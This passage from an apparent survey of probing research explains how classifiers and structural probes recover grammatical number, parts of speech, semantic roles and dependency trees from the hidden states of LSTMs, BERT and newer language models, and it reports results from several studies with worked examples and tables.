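The invented probe from earlier, with w = (2, −1) and no constant, gave "plural" a probability of 0.27 for the state (0.2, 1.4). If the subject is plural, the step adds 0.5 × 0.73 × (2, −1), or about (0.73, −0.37). The new state is (0.93, 1.03), and the probability of "plural" rises to 0.70. If the probe had already given the correct answer a probability near 1, y − p would have been close to zero and the state would hardly have changed.

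The intervention raised the language model's accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on the nonsense ones. The starting figures are slightly below those of Gulordava and colleagues, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not explain why. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the intervention, "suggests" was about twice as probable as "suggest", while the probabilities of the words in between had barely changed. The effect lasted into later words, where probes became more accurate, even those for the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

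The result is evidence that the direction found by the probe affects the model's choice of verb. If the probe had relied on a pattern that the rest of the network did not use, moving the state along that direction should not have favoured the correct verb. The model did not become better at agreement by itself, however, because the researchers supplied the correct answer for every sentence.

The effect is modest, though. On the 41 original sentences, the rise from 78.1 to 85.4 percent is a net gain of three sentences, from 32 to 35. The result on the nonsense set is more convincing, with a net gain of 18 out of 369. Most of the model's errors remained in both sets, which may mean that the step was too small, that the attractor later overwrote the correction, or that the probe had found only part of what the model uses. A stronger experiment would also push the state towards the wrong number,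 to see whether correct verbs became incorrect, and compare the results with random changes of the same size, but Giulianelli and colleagues reported neither test.

### Two units that carry number

A probe on a whole layer can use all 650 units at once, so it doesn't show how many of them the model needs. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated (set to zero) each of the same English LSTM's 1,300 units in turn and measured agreement on simple sentences built from templates.

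Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out for how much accuracy fell without them. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 48.0 percent on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. Removing unit 988 reduced it from 87.2 to 54.2 percent on the reverse pattern, as in "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the verb came directly after the subject, removing either unit barely reduced accuracy.

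An LSTM's gates allow one unit to store the subject's grammatical number until the verb. At a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and a negative value enters its cell. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" has little effect on the cell. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's outgoing weights to singular and plural verb forms differ in sign, so its value makes the singular forms more likely. Unit 776 works in the same way for plural subjects.

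These gates need a signal that indicates when the verb has arrived. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it with a linear regression probe that predicted, at each word, how many phrases of the sentence were still open. The probe explained 85 percent of the variation, and one of its largest weights was on unit 1150. This unit is active from the subject to the main verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then drops sharply. It also has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. Its activity therefore helps both units keep their contents and limits input from new nouns. Ablating it together with the other heavily weighted units reduced accuracy on sentences with attractors.

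The other units also carry number, but only briefly. The researchers trained a linear probe at the subject on all units except the two number units. It predicted the subject's number correctly for a few words, but its predictions reversed at the attractor because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun. This probably explains much of what Giulianelli and colleagues saw, with the short-range units supplying the "surface" code and the two long-range units supplying the "deep" one.

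The two studies locate errors differently. Giulianelli and colleagues found signs that errors began at the subject, while Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units almost always held the correct number, even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-range units. Both accounts could be true, since a whole-layer probe mixes the two kinds of unit, and a model is unlikely to misread the subject in template sentences with common nouns.

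A probe with the labels "singular" and "plural" also treats the two as equal alternatives, but the model treats singular as the default. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the same LSTM's states into the part that came from a chosen word and the part that came from elsewhere. With only the part that came from the constants in its gates, the model favoured singular verbs almost every time, whatever the subject. It chose plural verbs because of evidence from a plural subject. Word frequency cannot explain the singular default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

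LSTMs trained on Italian also relied on a few units and defaulted to the singular. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In every one, removing at most three units reduced accuracy to chance on plural subjects with singular attractors. Removing more units made the models choose singular verbs most of the time.

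If so few units carry number over a distance, the model should be unable to keep track of two subjects at once. In "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", it has to remember "boys" until "know" and also "farmer" until "watches". As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the Italian model did better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance. The limit does not apply to all language models. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that large transformers given a few examples match or exceed people on nested agreement.

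### Basque, where the verb agrees with more than its subject

Basque verbs agree with the subject, the direct object and the indirect object, while English verbs agree only with the subject. In the Basque equivalent of "The cashiers gave the books to the customer", the verb form marks the number of all three nouns. Word order is fairly free, and suffixes on the nouns indicate their roles. The common suffix *-ak* is ambiguous because it can mark either a singular subject of a verb that has an object (the ergative case) or a plural noun that is an object or the subject of a verb without one (the absolutive case).

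In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) trained an LSTM that read each sentence in both directions, with one verb hidden, to predict whether each of the verb's arguments was singular, plural or absent. Accuracy was 87.1 percent for the ergative, 93.8 percent for the absolutive and 98.0 percent for the dative, which marks the indirect object. The dative figure overstates the network's performance, because few sentences have an indirect object and the network detected only 54.9 percent of them. Linzen and colleagues' LSTM had scored over 99 percent on ordinary English sentences.

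Part of this gap comes from the task, because Basque speakers often omit the ergative noun and the sentence may then not contain the answer. The researchers therefore added a second task. They removed the case suffixes from the nouns, left the verbs intact, and trained a network to restore the suffixes. The network has to work out which verb each noun belongs to.

Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to test whether the network was relying on the nearest verb as a shortcut. From the hidden state at each word, the probe predicted whether the closest verb was the one the word belonged to. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), a linear probe was 70.2 percent accurate where the network had restored the right suffix and 56.2 percent accurate where it had not. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.4 percent. They took this as tentative evidence that the network used local shortcuts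 instead of sentence structure. The evidence is weak, because the 14-point gap shrank to about six points with an MLP probe. When the network was wrong, its hidden states evidently still contained some of the information, in a form that the linear probe could not decode.

Basque differs from English in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference causes the difficulty. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, 2019) therefore used artificial versions of English that differed in chosen features of grammar. Training an LSTM to predict the number of the object as well as the subject raised its accuracy on subjects from 94.7 to 95.7 percent. Word order mattered more. Accuracy on subjects was 95.4 percent with the verb between subject and object, as in English, but 90.6 percent with the verb last, as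 is common in Basque. Placing the object between subject and verb raised the share of sentences with attractors from 13 to 78 percent. With random word order and no case endings, accuracy fell to 88.6 percent, while clear case endings made the task easier in every order. The more likely causes of the difficulty with Basque are therefore its word order and the ambiguous *-ak*. In the original Basque experiment, leaving out sentences with *-ak* had raised accuracy on the ergative from 87.1 to 90.9 percent.

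## Which other properties of language have been probed, and where were they found?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built sets of probing tasks that cover many properties of language besides number agreement. These tasks also let researchers compare different networks and different layers.

### Ten tasks for whole sentences

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues designed ten tasks that need only one vector per sentence. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a collection of books, and an automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels.

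Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence. In one, the probe sorts sentences into six length ranges, and in the other, it identifies which of 1,000 fairly common words a sentence contains.

Three tasks concern syntax. In the first, the probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" The second asks for the depth of the parse tree, which shows how phrases nest inside one another. Long sentences tend to have deeper trees, so the researchers sampled sentences to remove this link. The third asks for the sequence of top-level phrases. For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

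Conneau and colleagues called the other five tasks semantic, while admitting that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. In three of them, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject, or the number of the object. No target word appears in both the training and test data, so the probe cannot just memorise that "dogs" is plural. In the odd-word task, the probe detects a replaced word, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". In the clause-order task, it detects reversed clauses, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

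The table shows the accuracy of MLP probes on three kinds of sentence vector. One is the average of the word vectors. The other two come from bidirectional LSTMs that read those word vectors, one with random weights and one trained to translate English into French.

| Task | Most common label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Translation LSTM | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
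| Length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
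| Odd word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Clause order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Some scores exceed the ceiling. For tense and number, the ceiling is the share of labels that a linguist judged correct in 200 sampled sentences, so it is uncertain by about five points either way. A probe can also exceed it by reproducing the parser's mistakes. An LSTM trained to output parse trees from the same parser reached 95.1 percent on subject number, which Conneau and colleagues thought was probably an artefact.

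Averaged vectors do well on tense because the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in 95 percent of the test sentences. In 76 percent, the subject has the same grammatical number as the majority of the nouns. A probe can therefore score well on subject number without any information about which noun is the subject, so a high score here is much weaker evidence than success on sentences with attractors.

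On the odd-word task, the LSTM scored 73 percent both with random weights and after training. In a small comparison with human judges, the untrained network labelled 83 percent of the sentences as modified, although only 52 percent were. Training helped more with top-level phrases, object number and clause order.

Training also made individual words harder to extract. Accuracy on word content fell from 88.8 percent to 58.3 percent for the translation LSTM, and was 17.5 percent for an LSTM trained to reproduce its own input. Reproducing the input requires the words, so Conneau and colleagues suspected that this LSTM's vectors encode them in a form too complex for the probe.

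### Parts of speech and word forms

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed LSTMs trained to translate TED talks. The encoder computes a hidden state for each word of the original sentence, and the decoder uses these states to produce the translation. MLP probes predicted each word's part of speech and a finer label for its grammatical form. Arabic had 42 part-of-speech labels and 1,969 of the finer ones.

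Probes identified parts of speech much more accurately when the encoder built each word's vector from its letters instead of starting from one vector per word. In an Arabic-to-English system, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 93.7 percent. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the gain on words absent from the training data was 37.6 points. Arabic writes the definite article as a prefix and usually marks plurals with suffixes, so the letters often reveal a word's grammatical form even when the word is new.

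The encoder's training task mattered too. Belinkov and colleagues found that Arabic hidden states were best for predicting grammatical labels when the target language was English, worse with German and worst with Hebrew. They had expected the opposite, since translating into a language with many word forms might force the encoder to learn more about the forms of the original. A possible reason for the result is that the English system was the better translator. But doing well at the training task does not guarantee that grammar becomes easier to extract. A network trained to copy Arabic sentences did so almost perfectly, yet its hidden states were worse for predicting the labels than those of the translators.

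Belinkov and colleagues also compared how well parts of speech could be predicted from each layer. For French, accuracy was 92.1 percent on the initial word vectors, 95.1 percent on the first LSTM layer and 94.6 percent on the second. The pattern was the same in the other languages, except that the second layer did better than the first for Czech when the encoder used letters. Adding the second layer still improved translation, so they suggested that higher layers represent more about meaning. However, the two layers often differed by less than one percentage point.

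Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes on 17 tasks to compare several language models, including ELMo, built from LSTMs, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On newspaper text, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.3 percent for ELMo and 97.0 percent for the smaller BERT. Static word vectors reached 90.5 percent, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Context mattered more for identifying the role of a preposition, such as whether "in" introduces a time or a place. On that task, static vectors scored 40.8 and BERT scored 79.6.

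The first LSTM layer was again the best for most tasks, in two-layer and four-layer versions of ELMo. In transformers, the best layer varied with the task but was usually near the middle. Liu and colleagues also measured how well each layer of ELMo could predict neighbouring words, which was its original training task. Higher LSTM layers did this better but did worse on the probing tasks, so they seem to contain less general information and more that is specific to predicting words. This may explain why Giulianelli and colleagues found the subject's number easier to extract from the second layer of their LSTM, since that number is needed to predict the next verb.

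Some conclusions depended on the probe. On the task of finding the words that make a sentence ungrammatical, a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4 and an MLP probe scored 47.5. A probe with its own LSTM, which could combine the vectors of several words, scored 48.9. The MLP did nearly as well from one word's vector alone, so that vector must have contained most of the information in a non-linear form. A linear probe on the larger BERT scored 46.5, so BERT either had more of this information or stored it more simply.

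The result was different when the task was to name the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. The linear probe scored 67.5 and the MLP 78.8. The LSTM probe reached 85.0 by drawing on other words, and Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vector for the word itself did not capture all the necessary information.

The first LSTM layer of an untrained ELMo averaged 39 across tasks, compared with 79 for the trained one and 61 for static vectors. The untrained LSTMs of Conneau and colleagues performed well, but they received trained word vectors as input, whereas the untrained ELMo started from random ones.

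### Relations between words and phrases

Edge probing extends the method to relations. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) treated grammatical analysis as a set of labelled links, or edges, each attached to one or two spans of text. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the label on the link between "pushed" and "Mary" marks Mary as the one who acts.

The probe receives the positions of the spans and predicts the label. It combines the word vectors within each span into one vector, using learned weights, then joins the two span vectors and passes them through a small MLP, which gives a separate probability for each possible label. The probe has no access to the words outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the hidden states inside them.

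The table gives the same probe's scores on the larger, 24-layer version of BERT and on BERT's initial word vectors, which contain no context. Scores are F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 100.

| Property | Example | Word vectors only | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Phrase type | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
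| Grammatical relation | "Atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity type | "Disney" is an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role | Mary does the pushing in "Mary pushed John" | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "it" refers to "Disney" | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Role properties | Mary is aware that she is pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Real-world relation | "pressure" caused the "burst" | 56.2 | 82.4 |

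The last column is hard to interpret without the one before it. Entity type has one of the highest scores, but context adds less than five points because the name alone usually identifies the type. Tenney and colleagues found that context generally helped more with syntax than with meaning across the models they tested. Real-world relations seem to be an exception, but many are easy to guess from a keyword such as "caused". Giving the probe on static vectors a list of the words in the sentence closed more than 70 percent of the gap between it and ELMo.

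Much of the useful context also came from nearby words. A probe on ELMo's static vectors that could see two words on either side closed 79 percent of the gap to the full model, averaged over the tasks, and closed it completely for phrase types. The LSTM helped over longer distances. As the distance between two grammatically related words grew from zero to eight words, ELMo's score fell by only seven points, while the scores for the nearby-word probes dropped rapidly.

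BERT's largest gain over ELMo on these eight properties was in coreference, where it scored 91.4 to ELMo's 84.0. It still had difficulty with a harder set of pronouns, as in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where "they" could grammatically mean either group. BERT scored 61.4 on such sentences, with a margin of error of about six points, and its word vectors alone scored 53.0.

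### Does BERT process grammar before meaning?

Traditional language software worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next analysed the syntax, and later ones identified semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing and devised two measures to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

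For the first, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers:

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here h₀ is the initial word vector, h₁ to h_L are the hidden states of the L layers, and γ is an overall scale. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns a separate set for each property. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer number weighted by s, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ.

For the second measure, the researchers train a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from layer ℓ is

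Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

and the "expected layer" is Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose a network with three layers gives scores of 80, 90, 94 and 95 as the probe gains access to each layer. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4. The examples that the probe already gets right at layer 0 do not count.

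Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported a consistent order across the layers of the 24-layer BERT, with parts of speech first, followed by phrase types, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order. Most of the gains came in the first seven layers, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Their explanation for the early gains was that simple word statistics are enough for many examples and only the hard ones need later layers.

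Individual sentences could depart from this order, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick showed on a conference poster with the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The 12-layer BERT first represented "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, the probes identified it as the thing being "smoked", and over layers 3 to 7 the entity label changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role seems to have helped determine the entity type, a supposedly more basic property.

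Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argued that the evidence for the general order was inconclusive. They began with a similar claim by Jawahar and colleagues (2019), who ran the ten sentence tasks on each layer of the 12-layer BERT and placed surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The best layers for the two surface tasks were low, at 3 and 4. But the best layers for the syntactic tasks (6, 7 and 9) overlapped with those for the semantic tasks (6, 7, 9, 9 and 12). Even these positions are uncertain, because accuracy on tense differed by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

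Niu and colleagues calculated how closely each measure followed the pipeline order across the eight edge-probing tasks. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32, and not statistically significant, for the centre of gravity. They also objected to the expected layer itself, because the gains for the most semantic tasks were spread over almost the whole network. Perfectly even gains over 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, so a semantic task can get a later expected layer than a syntactic one without being concentrated in later layers. For every task, the largest single gain came within the first four layers.

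Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for word positions and for layers and can adjust both for each sentence. They trained it on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random starts. The surface tasks again drew on lower layers, and the syntactic and semantic tasks could not be separated by layer. On the swapped-words task, the highest-weighted layer varied much more between sentences with one random start than with another, so part of what looks like a property of BERT can come from training the probe.

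Niu and colleagues' results are compatible with BERT processing syntax and meaning in parallel, with the semantic information spread more evenly across layers. They do not show that all properties emerge together. They are also consistent with the original finding that harder properties keep improving in later layers, but that finding doesn't require a sequence of separate stages.

The best layer also differs between models with the same number of layers. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, probed RoBERTa, an improved BERT, and its multilingual relative XLM-R. For English parts of speech and grammatical relations, they chose layer 3 of RoBERTa and layer 9 of XLM-R. They based this choice on high accuracy and on how far accuracy on a category fell when they subtracted that category's average vector.

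They then applied this subtraction across categories to see whether related ones share a representation. Subtracting the average vector for auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has done", reduced accuracy on ordinary verbs by 53 percent. Subtracting the average vector for ordinary verbs reduced accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11 percent. Subtracting random vectors had little effect. Related parts of speech overlapped in a similar way in Italian and Greek.

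### Word meaning and grammaticality in newer models

Most large language models since BERT generate text from left to right, so a word's hidden state cannot draw on later words. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, demonstrated this with five-word sentences and two Llama-family models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. They used probes to predict whether the subject or object was animate from the final hidden state of each word in turn. The probes did badly on Llama when the word came before that noun, but did well on BERT at every position.

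This limit had little effect on probes for word meaning when they received the hidden state of the word itself. Feng and colleagues trained probes to predict how concrete or abstract people had rated a word in its context, and the unmodified Llama models did about as well as BERT. Extra training that let Llama use context on both sides improved its representations of later words but weakened those of earlier ones. Probes on larger models often predicted the ratings no better than probes on smaller ones.

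In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a model trained on their text may give the error a higher probability than a grammatical sentence with an unusual meaning. The researchers tested whether grammaticality can be predicted better from a model's hidden states than from the probability it assigns to a sentence.

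The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. One damaged sentence was "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away". Another language model classified about 94 percent of a sample of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. They then trained a logistic-regression probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies, using the hidden state at the last token, usually the final punctuation mark. They did this for six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with one to nine billion parameters. For each model, they chose the layer where the probe worked best on held-out sentences of the same kind.

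The comparison score was the average log-probability per token,

(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

where T is the number of tokens and w_t is the token at position t. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring low simply because they are long.

The tests came from three existing collections of English sentences. BLiMP contains pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. For all three collections, Wang and colleagues also calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.50 on both measures. The table shows the range over the six models, including the 95 percent confidence intervals.

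| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage over probability was larger when the sentences did not come in matched pairs. Paired sentences share most of their words, so a difference in probability mainly reflects the error, whereas the probabilities of unrelated sentences also depend on topic and rare words. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because only the probe was trained to detect faulty sentences. However, the faulty sentences in its training data had only crude, random damage, and the probe generalised to subtler errors. For subject-verb agreement in the smaller Gemma model, accuracy on pairs was 0.97 with the probe and 0.83 with probability.

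The probe's advantage did not extend to every kind of grammar. On ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the reader can supply, probability was more accurate on sentence pairs in all six models. The probe was also worse than probability at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The plausibility result supports the researchers' interpretation, since a general detector of odd sentences should have done well there.

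The rank correlation between the grammaticality probe's score and the sentence's probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.47 across models and test sets. Adding the probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve its performance. A separate linear probe predicted the probability fairly well from the hidden states, explaining 51 to 68 percent of its variation at the last token. The hidden states therefore contain information about both grammaticality and probability, and the grammaticality probe does not simply measure probability.

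The best layer was near the middle for most models, as Liu and colleagues had found for earlier transformers. It was layer 11 of 32 in the larger Llama model and layer 10 of 16 in the smaller one. But the signal was spread out. Wang and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers and kept 0.01 percent of the numbers, about ten in total. Probes on the most useful numbers worked well on BLiMP, and probes on randomly chosen ones still did better than chance.

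The English probes also worked to some extent on languages absent from their training data. On the larger Gemma model, their AUC was 0.83 for Swedish (compared with 0.66 for probability), 0.70 for Japanese (0.59) and 0.65 for Russian (0.47). The gains were much smaller on the smallest Llama model, and probability was more accurate than the probes on matched pairs of Dutch sentences for all four models tested. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because English dominates the models' training text.

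## Can a probe recover a whole syntax tree?

An edge probe receives two pieces of a sentence and labels the link between them. Because the researcher chooses the pieces, a high score doesn't show that the hidden states encode which words belong together. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that reconstructs all the links in a sentence at once.

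### Trees as distances

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of links between words. One word, usually the main verb, is the root, and every other word depends on exactly one word, its head. In "The dogs near the fence bark", the root is "bark". "Dogs" depends on "bark" as its subject, and "fence" depends on "dogs" because it helps identify them. "Near" and the second "the" depend on "fence", and the first "The" depends on "dogs". These links, or edges, form a tree, meaning they connect all the words without a loop, so this six-word sentence has five edges.

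The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Fence" and "bark" are neighbours in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree, because the path goes through "dogs". "Dogs" and "bark" are four words apart in the sentence but one edge apart in the tree. The table gives all the distances.

| | The | dogs | near | the | fence | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
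| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| near | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| fence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| bark | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Word pairs at distance 1 are the tree's edges, so the distances are enough to rebuild the tree. Tree distance would also help with number agreement, since the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than any attractor is.

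The tree above follows Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme. Hewitt and Manning used the older Stanford Dependencies, in which "fence" depends on "near", so it is three steps from "bark".

### How the structural probe works

The structural probe is a matrix B that multiplies every hidden state. Training looks for a B that makes the squared length of the difference between two words match their tree distance:

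‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here h_i and h_j are the hidden states of the two words and d(i, j) is their tree distance. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

summed over all pairs of words. The same B has to work for every sentence. It can ignore most of the hidden state, which also has to encode much besides syntax.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones, but left the reason open. Part of the reason may be geometric. "The", "fence" and "bark" are each one step from "dogs" and two steps from one another. With ordinary distances, any two of them would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "dogs", which is impossible for three points. Squared distances avoid the problem. If "bark" is at zero and each edge is one unit long and at right angles to all the others, the vector for "near" is the sum of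 the three edges that lead to it from "bark". By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared length is 3, which is the tree distance between the two words. The squared distance between any other pair of words matches their tree distance in the same way.

A real probe's distances are only approximate, so researchers convert them into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One method adds the shortest available edge at each step and skips any that would close a loop. Suppose a probe gives these squared distances: The–dogs 0.9, the–fence 1.0, near–fence 1.1, dogs–bark 1.2, fence–bark 1.3 and dogs–fence 1.4, with all other pairs farther apart. The method selects the first five edges, which connect all the words. Four of them are correct, but fence–bark should be dogs–fence.

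The standard score is the share of true edges that the probe recovers, here 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. This is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), or "edge accuracy" for short. It ignores which of two linked words is the head (undirected) and what kind of link joins them (unlabelled).

To find the direction of each edge, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix B, the depth probe, so that ‖Bh_i‖² matches a word's depth. Depth is the number of steps from the root, so "bark" has depth 0, "dogs" 1 and "fence" 2. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

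### Results against the baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on newspaper sentences with hand-annotated structure. The table shows edge accuracy, the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root, and the rank correlation between true and predicted depths.

| Input | Edge accuracy | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
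| ELMo's static word vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained LSTM on those vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT, 12-layer version, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT, 24-layer version, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 | 0.88 |

Linking each word to the next recovers almost half the edges, because many English words depend on a neighbour. The static vectors do worse, since they don't contain word order. The best baseline is the untrained LSTM, whose trees mostly differ only slightly from this word-to-word chain. Training raised ELMo's edge accuracy by about 17 points over the untrained LSTM.

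The hidden states have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but increasing the size of B's output beyond 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve accuracy.

A more complex probe would almost certainly recover more edges, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledged, but they were testing the strict hypothesis that one linear transformation turns distances between hidden states into distances in the tree. The choice of score also matters. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe with an equally simple parser trained to get the tree right rather than all the distances. The parser had higher edge accuracy in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe's predicted distances correlated better with the true ones.

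Probes have not recovered steadily better trees from newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that 13 structural probes on language models were most accurate in the middle layers, with edge accuracies of 56 to 67 percent. Those figures come from different sentences and a different annotation scheme, so they don't show a decline since BERT.

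### Adding labels and directions

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), splits B into two steps:

d̄ ⊙ V h

The matrix V rotates the hidden state without changing any distances, and the vector d̄ then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. A direction whose factor is near zero has almost no influence on the predicted tree. This form is easier to interpret but no more powerful in principle, because any square matrix amounts to a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation (allowing for mirror images), and the last rotation leaves all distances unchanged. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained both probes on 32 models and found that the two probes' scores were strongly correlated.

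Neither probe's distances distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", where the same words stand at the same distances. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore trained a polar probe that also uses the direction of the difference s = h_i − h_j. Its loss adds a second term to the structural probe's:

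L = L_structural + λ · mean of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − same)²

Here s and s′ are the differences for two edges, and "same" is 1 if the edges have the same label and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Training therefore makes the vectors for all subject edges point the same way, at right angles to those for object edges. To label a new edge, the researcher compares its vector with the average vector for each label and chooses the closest match. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

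With the polar probe on Llama 2, Mistral and BERT, two edges with the same label were more closely aligned than two with different labels 95 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent for the structural probe, 80 percent for the raw hidden states, and 50 percent, which is chance, for a polar probe on an untrained model. Diego-Simón and colleagues had not expected the raw states to do so well. They suggested that words with the same part of speech lie close together, so the difference between a verb's vector and a noun's already carries some information about the link between the words. The untrained model lacks even useful word vectors, so that baseline can't show how much of the polar probe's success comes from parts of speech.

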